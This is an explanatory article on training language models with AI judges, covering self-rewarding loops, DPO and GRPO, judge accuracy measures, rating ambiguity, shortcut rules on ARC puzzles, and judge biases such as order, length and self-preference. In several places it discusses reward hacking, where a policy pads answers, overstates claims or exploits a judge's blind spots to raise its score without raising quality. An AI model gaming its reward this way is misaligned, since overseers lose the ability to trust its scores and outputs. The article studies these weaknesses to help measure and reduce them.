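# Why AI Models Struggle to Improve by Grading Their Own Abstract Reasoning

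## How a language model is trained on its own judgements

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue almost any text but cannot reliably answer questions well. In much of the next stage, called post-training, the model now answers a question several times, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and an update shifts the model's probabilities towards the higher-scoring answers.

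A few lines of code can score the answers to some questions, but most need a person or a model to judge them. Since about 2022, developers have increasingly used language models as judges, sometimes including the model being trained. If this worked without limit, a model could keep improving with no outside help. So far the results are uneven and tend to be weakest on abstract reasoning, where telling a good answer from a plausible one may take much of the skill needed to write a good one.

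### Policies, rewards and judges

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which models learn from scores. The *policy* is the model being trained, which produces the answers. The *reward* is the score an answer receives.

A *checkable reward* (usually called a "verifiable reward" in the technical literature) comes from a mechanical test, such as whether the final number matches the known one, the program passes its unit tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest version, a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. A checkable reward can still be wrong. For example, unit tests cover only some of the cases a program has to handle, so a wrong program can pass, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point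 out in *Rate or Fate?*.

A *judge* is a language model or reward model whose scores or preferences are used to evaluate answers. A reward model is a network that outputs a single number for an answer, usually after training on comparisons. Some judges are given a correct answer for comparison, but a *reference-free judge* is given only the question and the answer to evaluate. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used a simple reference-free judge to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to solve arithmetic puzzles and integrals. A frozen copy of the same model received each question with the proposed solution and replied "correct" or "incorrect", which served as the reward.

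Judges also differ in what they have to produce. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort the prompts into four formats: a score on a scale, a yes-or-no verdict, a choice between two answers, and a choice from a longer list. For training, the important difference is between scoring one answer and comparing two. A developer can use scores to rank any number of answers, but only if the judge applies the scale consistently from one call to the next. Comparisons don't need a consistent scale, and Gu and colleagues report that language models agree with people more closely when they compare than when they score. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good, because the judge picks a winner even when both answers are wrong proofs.

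### Why developers want judged rewards

Nobody can write a unit test for an essay, a piece of advice, an explanation or a research plan. Even where a mechanical test is possible, writing it may take more effort than it is worth. Simonds and colleagues give the example of a design for an M4 bolt. A person can easily see whether the design meets the specification, but would need a very long time to write down all the rules a program would have to check.

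The alternative is to pay people to judge the model's answers, which is slow and expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that its author still updates, puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from a strong model at less than a cent.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models of seven to eight billion parameters when trained on human-labelled data and on data that language models both wrote and labelled, with the same amount spent on each. The paper estimated that a human-labelled example cost 1.30 dollars, while a synthetic example cost about one cent for helpful conversation and two cents for a summary. On helpfulness, most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data needed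 13,000 dollars to become competitive, and it overtook the synthetic peak for only two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never caught up with synthetic data.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, another language model gave the final grades. It agreed with two human annotators (both authors of the paper) 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, but the check covered only 50 comparisons per task. Second, the benefit of synthetic data levelled off well before spending reached 1,000 dollars, and for one model it reversed. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the ceiling to data quality, since one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic data has much less noise than human preference data but much more bias.

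### One round of self-rewarding training

An early large-scale use of such labels was Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A language model compared pairs of answers using a written list of principles, and its choices were used to train a separate reward model, which then stayed fixed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) removed the separate model. The model being trained judged its own answers, so each round of training changed both how it answered and how it judged.

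They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on two small sets of examples. One held 3,200 questions with human-written answers. The other held 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A model had written those evaluations, but the researchers kept only the ones whose scores ranked the answers as human annotators had. So even this "self-rewarding" model began with some human judgement. The result was a model called M1, and a round then went as follows:

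1. A fixed model, not the policy, wrote new user requests in the style of the human examples.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each request.
3. M1 graded each answer from 0 to 5. Grades varied from one attempt to the next, so it graded every answer three times and the researchers took the average.
4. The best-scoring and worst-scoring answers to each request formed a preference pair. Where the two scores were equal, the researchers dropped the pair.
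5. Training on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2.

M2 then went through the same steps, with 6,942 pairs, to give M3.

The grading prompt in step 3 gave an answer one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being direct and well organised, and being expert, insightful and tailored to the user. No point depended explicitly on the answer being correct. Yuan and colleagues also found that the prompt's wording greatly affected how often the model agreed with people. An early version of the model ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time with this additive scale, but 26.6% of the time with another five-point prompt that described levels of quality instead of adding up points.

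The loop worked by the measures used at the time. When GPT-4 graded the answers, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of test requests and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 by a similar margin. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. A fourth round raised it to 23.0%, about half the previous gain, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to run out. The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. The later models also did better in a small blind comparison that the authors graded themselves.

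The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so part of the gain may come from length. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model had begun *reward hacking*, which means raising its score without raising its quality. The model improved least at mathematics and logic. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later described self-rewarding methods in general as performing poorly on mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the model gained little in these areas because their starting examples contained few reasoning tasks. The model could equally have been a poor judge of mathematics, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

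Much stronger models have since replaced the ones involved. The term "self-rewarding" is now also used for rewards that involve no written judgement. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, uses the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer as the reward. Other methods reward whichever answer a majority of the model's attempts agree on.

### Preference optimisation

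Step 5 of the loop used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The older procedure first fitted a reward model to a set of comparisons, then trained the policy to score highly on that model. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

It needs a frozen copy of the model from before the update, called the reference model. For each pair, the procedure measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become than it was under the reference model, does the same for the rejected answer, and widens the gap between the two. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them. The quantity to minimise is

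$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may stray from the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value in the self-rewarding experiment, the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order get more weight.

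This formula uses only the order of the two answers. A pair that the judge scored 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair it scored 3.3 and 3.0. If the judge got the order wrong, DPO will raise the probability of the worse answer.

### Group-relative optimisation

*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, uses the size of the scores. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning generally uses an *advantage*, a measure of how much better an answer is than the policy's average. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate that average. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and averages their scores. An answer's advantage is its score minus this average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

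Take four answers that a judge scores 5, 4, 2 and 1. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.58.

| Answer | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | +1.26 |
| B | 4 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −1.26 |

The update makes A and B more probable and C and D less so, in proportion to the last column. The full method also limits how far the policy can move in one step and penalises drift from a reference model. Real groups are often larger; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the results depend on group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. If we calculated the standard deviation here by dividing by three instead of four, which is the other common convention, A's advantage would be 1.10.

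A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, because only relative scores count. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Because of the division, scores of 4.2, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.8 produce exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, so small and possibly accidental differences in a judge's scores can affect the policy as much as large ones. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division, but it gives a weaker signal from hard questions where only one or two of the answers are correct.

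GRPO works the same way whether the rewards come from a judge or a mechanical test. If one answer in four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If a judge mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and both accepted answers get +1. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one, and reinforces the right one about two fifths less than before.

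### Measuring a judge's errors

How much such mistakes matter depends on how often they happen, and on which kind they are. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Here is an invented judge at work on 100 answers to hard questions, of which 20 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
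|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is 16 out of 20, or 0.80, and the false-positive rate is 24 out of 80, or 0.30. *Discrimination*, written J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.50. Statisticians call it Youden's index, and Rad and colleagues use it to summarise how informative a reward is. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

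Accuracy would be a poor substitute for J. This judge gives the right verdict on 72 answers out of 100, while a judge that rejected every answer would be right on 80. But that judge's J would be zero, and it would give the policy nothing to learn from.

J also does not measure what share of the rewarded answers are wrong, which depends on how many of the policy's answers are correct. In the table, 24 of the 40 rewarded answers are wrong because wrong answers are so common on hard questions. If 80 of the 100 answers had been correct, a judge with the same two rates would have accepted 70, only 6 of them wrong. The rates themselves depend on the questions and on the kind of answers the policy writes, and Rad and colleagues allow for them to drift as training changes those answers.

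Both rates require yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge gives scores instead, a developer has to choose a pass mark first. If it compares two answers, the nearest equivalent is how often it prefers a right answer to a wrong one, which a judge choosing at random would do half the time. All of these measures require somebody to know already which answers are correct. That is easy to arrange for a sum or an integral, but for an essay or a research plan it may not even be clear what "correct" would mean.

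## What makes an evaluation subjective

People call an evaluation "subjective" for several reasons. Some evaluations take expert judgement even though they have a correct answer, such as checking whether a long proof is valid. Choosing the better of two good essays also takes judgement, but there may be no correct answer. A stronger judge could help with the proof and make no difference to the essays, so it helps to separate these cases before asking how often judges are wrong.

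### Four situations and what an error means in each

In the simplest case, a mechanical test can check the answer. For an integral, a program can differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function. A judge makes an error whenever its verdict differs from the test result, so errors are easy to count. The task is objective even if a developer chooses to use a judge, as Simonds and colleagues did for integrals.

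Other questions have a factual answer that takes judgement to find. Suppose a researcher tests a forecasting method in one river basin and writes that it works in every basin. The claim goes beyond the evidence, so a judge that accepts it has made a mistake. But no general program can detect this kind of mistake. Somebody has to compare the claim with the evidence carefully, and that person can be wrong too. Grading a proof written in ordinary language is a similar problem.

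A task can also be underspecified, so that several answers are right. A website's owner might ask whether a comment is toxic without saying whether a quoted insult counts. If a comment quotes one, "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. A judge errs only if no reasonable reading of the task supports its answer, though it may still choose a reading that the owner would not have chosen.

Finally, quality can depend on whose standard applies. One reader wants a short, direct answer and another wants every detail. If both answers are correct, a judge that prefers the short one is wrong only by the second reader's standard. The developer has to decide whose standard to follow before the judge's choice can be called right or wrong.

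More capable judges should make fewer factual mistakes, but they still can't settle an underspecified question or choose the grading standard, because the answer they are reading doesn't contain the information they would need.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

A single task can combine all four situations. François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A program compares the solver's grid with the correct one, cell by cell, so ARC seems to offer an ideal checkable reward.

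Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked at the rules behind the grids. They used ConceptARC, which has 480 simpler puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "above and below" and "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each had to give a grid and state the rule in words. In the main version, the models saw the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

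The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. A *correct-unintended* rule fits all the examples but misses that idea. An *incorrect* rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended. It also produced the wrong grid. o3's rule, to delete all the smallest objects, did not fit the examples.

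An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colour numbers and, if there were several, return the second smallest. A program that checks only the grid would have marked this answer correct.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended rule | Correct grids with an incorrect rule |
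|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The last two columns are shares of each solver's correct grids. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify 19% of people's rules for correct grids. Excluding those rules raises the human figure to 8.9%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no colour numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with the text version.

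A model might not have found its answer using the rule it states. The researchers checked this as far as they could, and the grid matched the stated rule in at least 92% of the text cases they examined.

These models are old, and Beger and colleagues note that AI models now score above people on the original ARC puzzles. But such scores don't show which rules a model used. To test GPT-5.2, a model newer than o3, the researchers replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". Its accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77–81% to 63–67%, which suggests that it relied partly on the digits. It is an open question whether the latest models still do.

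### Rewarding the grid or the rule

A developer training a model on these puzzles could reward correct grids, which are easy to check exactly, but this would reinforce an unintended rule as strongly as the intended one whenever both give the right grid. It would also penalise some good reasoning. In the text version, Claude stated the intended rule for 30% of its wrong grids but failed to carry it out. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but drew the correct grid for only 29%.

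Rewarding the rule would avoid both problems, but then someone must decide which rules capture the intended idea. Beger and colleagues know of no objective or algorithmic way to do this. They suggest developing AI judges for the task, which again raises the question of whether the judge is right.

A possible compromise is to test each rule on extra grids where the shortcuts fail. ConceptARC already has three test grids for each set of examples, but this is not always enough. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude picked out the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule would have passed all the puzzle's test grids. A designer would have to anticipate the shortcut to catch it. Still, judging each puzzle once is much less work than judging every answer, and it can happen before training starts.

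A more basic objection is that an unintended rule that fits every example isn't clearly worse than the intended one. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules wrong. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the puzzle is underspecified until somebody adds a standard for choosing between them.

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents 200 grid puzzles that represent real-world objects and processes, such as melting ice. When several rules fit a puzzle's examples, the paper explicitly counts the one "most natural to humans" as correct. In a clock puzzle, for example, the correct rule is "rotate the hour hand by 90°" rather than "rotate the pointer on the right dial by 90°", although both fit. This standard is reasonable for a test of humanlike reasoning, but a model that chose the second rule would not have misread the examples.

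*ARCANA* shows that judgement can affect even the grading of grids. One author graded every answer by hand, with no second grader to compare against. That author marked some wrong grids as "typos", meaning that the solver had evidently found the rule but got a few cells wrong. Counting typos as correct raises Gemini 3 Pro's overall score from 29% to 43%, but GPT 5.2's only from 48% to 51%. The gap between the two models therefore shrinks from 19 points to 8, based on one person's judgement of which errors were typos.

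### Measuring agreement with kappa

Beger and colleagues measured how consistently people could classify rules. Four annotators independently sorted 192 rules, and on average two annotators chose the same class 84.8% of the time. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. For example, if nearly all the rules belonged to one class, two annotators could agree almost every time by nearly always guessing that class.

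*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected if each annotator used the classes as often as before but assigned them at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For the ConceptARC rules it was 0.70, which implies that chance agreement was about 49%. The annotators achieved about 36 of the 51 percentage points of possible agreement above chance. If chance agreement had been 80%, the same 84.8% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.24.

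Reports on judge models often give only raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judge models with human preferences on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. That gap probably overstates the effect of chance, because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

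A kappa of 0.70 is fairly good, but two annotators still disagreed on about one rule in seven. This limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge model's accuracy. If the model disagreed with an annotator equally often, the comparison alone couldn't show whether the model was worse than a second annotator. For their main results, the researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

### Agreement is not validity

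Kappa measures *reliability*, the consistency of verdicts between raters or from one attempt to the next. *Validity* is whether the verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure. A broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is perfectly reliable but not valid.

Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave almost the same verdicts when shown the same comparisons again, with reliability scores above 0.95, but both strongly favoured answers in a particular position. A judge that always chose the first answer would look perfectly consistent on this test, regardless of the answers' content.

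Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested validity more directly. They asked seven judge models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the format, style or word order, which should not have affected the verdict, while others made the claim stronger or broader, which should have changed it. Three human annotators sorted the edits into these two groups.

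On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They did best when an edit extended the claim to a new domain or strengthened a word such as "some", but even then they changed their verdict less than half the time. When an edit removed a hedge such as "may", they changed it 21% of the time.

The test was somewhat harder for the judges, who scored each version of a claim separately, than for the annotators, who saw both versions side by side. The researchers then used a cut-off to turn the scores into verdicts, so a judge could lower its score after an edit and still be counted as missing the edit. Even so, the result matters for training, because a policy could make its claims more confident than the evidence allows and a judge like these would often give it the same reward.

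An evaluation can produce wrong results even with a capable judge if the judge is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of language models working as a team. The researchers wanted to count false assertions, but the judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts. A model that reported a teammate's mistake could therefore appear to have made the mistake itself. Three capable judges reproduced the problem under the same scoring method, so replacing the judge would not have fixed it.

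### When more than one rating is right

People also disagree when a question is unclear. Chen and colleagues tried some edits that only added a phrase to identify something more precisely. One annotator thought that 32 of 46 such edits changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. That annotator had agreed with the others 88% of the time on the main set, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The instructions didn't specify whether naming something more precisely counts as claiming more.

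Researchers use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating is reasonable under the instructions given. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, trace it to missing context and vague terms such as "toxic". They argue that the usual way of checking LLM judges hides this indeterminacy, because human raters have to choose one rating even when they consider two reasonable.

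Suppose 20% of raters consider a comment toxic, 50% consider it harmless, and 30% think either label is reasonable. If the undecided raters split evenly when forced to choose, 35% of all raters will label the comment toxic and 65% will label it harmless. The majority label is then "harmless", although half of the raters find "toxic" reasonable. A website that wants to remove anything half its raters could reasonably call toxic should remove this comment, but it would keep the comment if it followed the majority label.

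The forced ratings also can't show whether any raters were undecided, because the same 35–65 split would appear if nobody was undecided and the raters disagreed. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full set of opinions can't be worked out from forced choices unless raters are told what to do when several ratings are reasonable.

Whether raters must choose a single answer can change which judge looks best. The researchers tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came second to last. When ratings could include more than one reasonable answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude matched human decisions 30% less well. However, the researchers had only forced choices from people, so they tried a range of assumptions about how often a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other.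 The result therefore shows how much a ranking can change, but real raters might have changed it less.

Developers can easily fix some of this by adding a "maybe" option and saying when to use it, or by asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. Where forced ratings already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in these experiments.

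When a reward can only be yes or no, the judge has to decide unclear cases one way or the other, and the policy is trained on those decisions, which vary between judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs and reports an average accuracy of 96.5% at classifying answers. On ambiguous items, however, two designs that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time. A developer who switches judge models may therefore change what the policy learns without noticing much difference in the judge's accuracy.

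### Judges with different standards

Judges can also disagree because they give different weight to the same qualities. In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues distinguish *perception*, how a judge compares two answers on qualities such as clarity or detail, from *prioritisation*, how much each quality affects its overall choice. They had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities.

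In one comparison of two home-workout plans, 8 of the 19 judges preferred one plan and 11 preferred the other. Yet all 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found plan A more insightful. Across the whole collection, when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on the individual qualities 85.9% of the time. This figure is somewhat biased towards agreement because it leaves out two judges with severe position bias and any comparison where a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

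The average also obscures how often judges disagree about correctness, which matters for reasoning tasks. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Random choices would agree about half the time. So disagreement about correctness is often about the facts, and different priorities can't explain all of it.

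Cao and colleagues also estimated each judge's priorities from its choices. Each judge's priorities were stable, but they differed from judge to judge. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, a standard that would be poorly suited to training a model to reason.

Developers can adjust such priorities fairly easily. The researchers kept each judge's comparisons of individual qualities and learned new weights for them from labels that reflected a chosen standard. Average agreement with that standard rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on new examples, and all 21 judges improved. For four judges they studied more closely, 256 labels per data source were enough for a gain. However, new weights can't correct a judge's mistakes about which answer is correct. Developers also still have to choose a standard, and standards can differ, as longer answers tended to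 win in one dataset and lose in another.

### Human graders are subjective too

People also disagree when they grade answers, so it may seem unfair to hold judge models to a stricter standard. The ConceptARC annotators disagreed on one rule in seven, and one person's leniency moved the *ARCANA* scores by up to 14 points. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to judge 21 pairs of answers on which the models had disagreed. Two people agreed on the better answer only 57.6% of the time, but on individual qualities 92.8% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues found that a judge model agreed with two people about as often as the two agreed with each other.

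The objection is right about questions of taste. Where no fact makes one answer better than another, a person's preference is no more correct than a model's, and the developer has to choose whose preferences to follow. The objection is also right that disagreeing with one human grader doesn't prove that a judge has made an error.

The case for calling an evaluation subjective is weaker when there is a fact to find. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the annotators agreed with each other about most of the edits that changed a claim, and the judges missed about two thirds of the edits the annotators agreed on. The annotators had the advantage of seeing both versions, but their agreement shows that the changes were visible.

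Human and model errors may also affect training differently. When several people grade the answers, some of their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. A single judge model can make the same mistake on thousands of answers, which fits Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic labels are less noisy but more biased than human ones.

Mistakes that people share don't cancel out either. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people. The participants solved about 80% to 90% of the puzzles, but their wrong answers were often similar, and on some puzzles five or more people submitted the same wrong grid. A developer who used the most popular answer as the label could reward one of those grids.

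## What a judge model gets wrong

A judge model can accept a wrong answer because it doesn't know enough to spot the mistake. It can also know enough and still choose badly because of something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for verdicts that depend on irrelevant features, and points out that earlier tests often counted gaps in knowledge as biases too. A more knowledgeable judge should make fewer errors from ignorance, but it may be just as biased.

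Research on these biases largely began with a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench and reported that judges tended to prefer answers that came first and answers that were longer. Judges have improved a lot since then, but unevenly.

### Order

The order of answers affects a judge model's verdict when it compares them, but not when it scores them one at a time. Researchers measure this effect by showing the judge the same pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested each of four judges this way on 1,200 pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent judge, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some reversals are unsurprising, because two summaries may be equally good and the judges couldn't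 declare a tie.

The favoured position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those choices were for the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured one position only slightly. Yet in the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only about 4 percentage points from an even split between the two positions. The best judges there, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were within half a point of an even split, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away.

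A judge model that does well on one task may do poorly on another. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 and several other strong models sometimes chose correctly when the designs appeared in one order but not the other, and this effect was among the clearest in Opus 4.6. A separate model read the reasoning behind the correct choice in these cases and found that Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. So Opus 4.6 could find the flaw in one order and still prefer the flawed design in the other.

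Developers can run the judge on each pair of answers in both orders and drop the pairs where the verdict changes, which takes twice the compute. Length and tone are harder to control for because they are part of the answer.

### Length, tone and authority

Zhou and colleagues built a test called JudgeBiasBench to measure 12 biases separately. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. To test for bias toward a confident tone, for example, they had a language model rewrite the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one less certain, while keeping the content as close as possible to the original. A stronger model then checked whether the better answer was still better, and the researchers dropped the pairs that failed. In the test for length bias, this left 291 of 500 pairs.

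The table shows how often a correct verdict became wrong after the change. "Authority" means adding citations or references, and "formatting" means making the answer look more attractive.

| Judge | Length | Authority | Confident tone | Formatting | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
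| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% | 53.2% | 30.8% |

Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, did much worse than the general-purpose models. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs was also a poor guide to how well a model's verdicts held up after the changes. Two reward models of the same size both ranked about 83% of the unaltered pairs correctly, but one then lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%.

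These rates overstate the bias of the stronger judges, because almost any rewording can tip a close verdict in either direction. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but it also changed 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. The net loss was 93 verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2%. For the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two numbers were 1,087 and 118, which looks far more like bias than chance. (A net figure can hide biases that pull in opposite directions, so it shouldn't replace the separate rates.)

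All the judges in the table are now old. Norman and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. This result is encouraging, but measuring that correlation is a weaker test than deliberately padding bad answers, which a policy can learn to do during training.

### Missing information

A judge model can't detect some mistakes, however capable it is, unless it sees the material that would reveal them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave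 a price range.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on a larger set of claims, using three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. We can convert their results to discrimination (J), the measure from the first section. Without the source material, the three judges had a J between 0.13 and 0.17, little better than chance. With it, their J rose to between 0.55 and 0.59.

### When a judge prefers its own answers

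*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote itself. This may be justified, since a strong model's answers often are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using questions with known answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two rates:

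- When the judge chose its own answer, how often was that answer correct?
- When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was correct, how often did it still choose its own?

For Qwen2.5-72B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first rate was about 97% and the second was 86%. Both can be high at once. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 cases, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5. It is then right in 95 of the 99 cases where it prefers itself, or 96%, but it also prefers itself in 80% of the cases where its own answer is wrong. The judge looks reliable overall but fails mainly on the questions where the policy most needs correcting.

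Even the 86% doesn't show that the model chose those answers *because* it had written them. A model that makes a mistake in a proof may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's proof. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier experiments with a control. For each question the judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how likely the judge was to choose the replacement. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4% that might be real.

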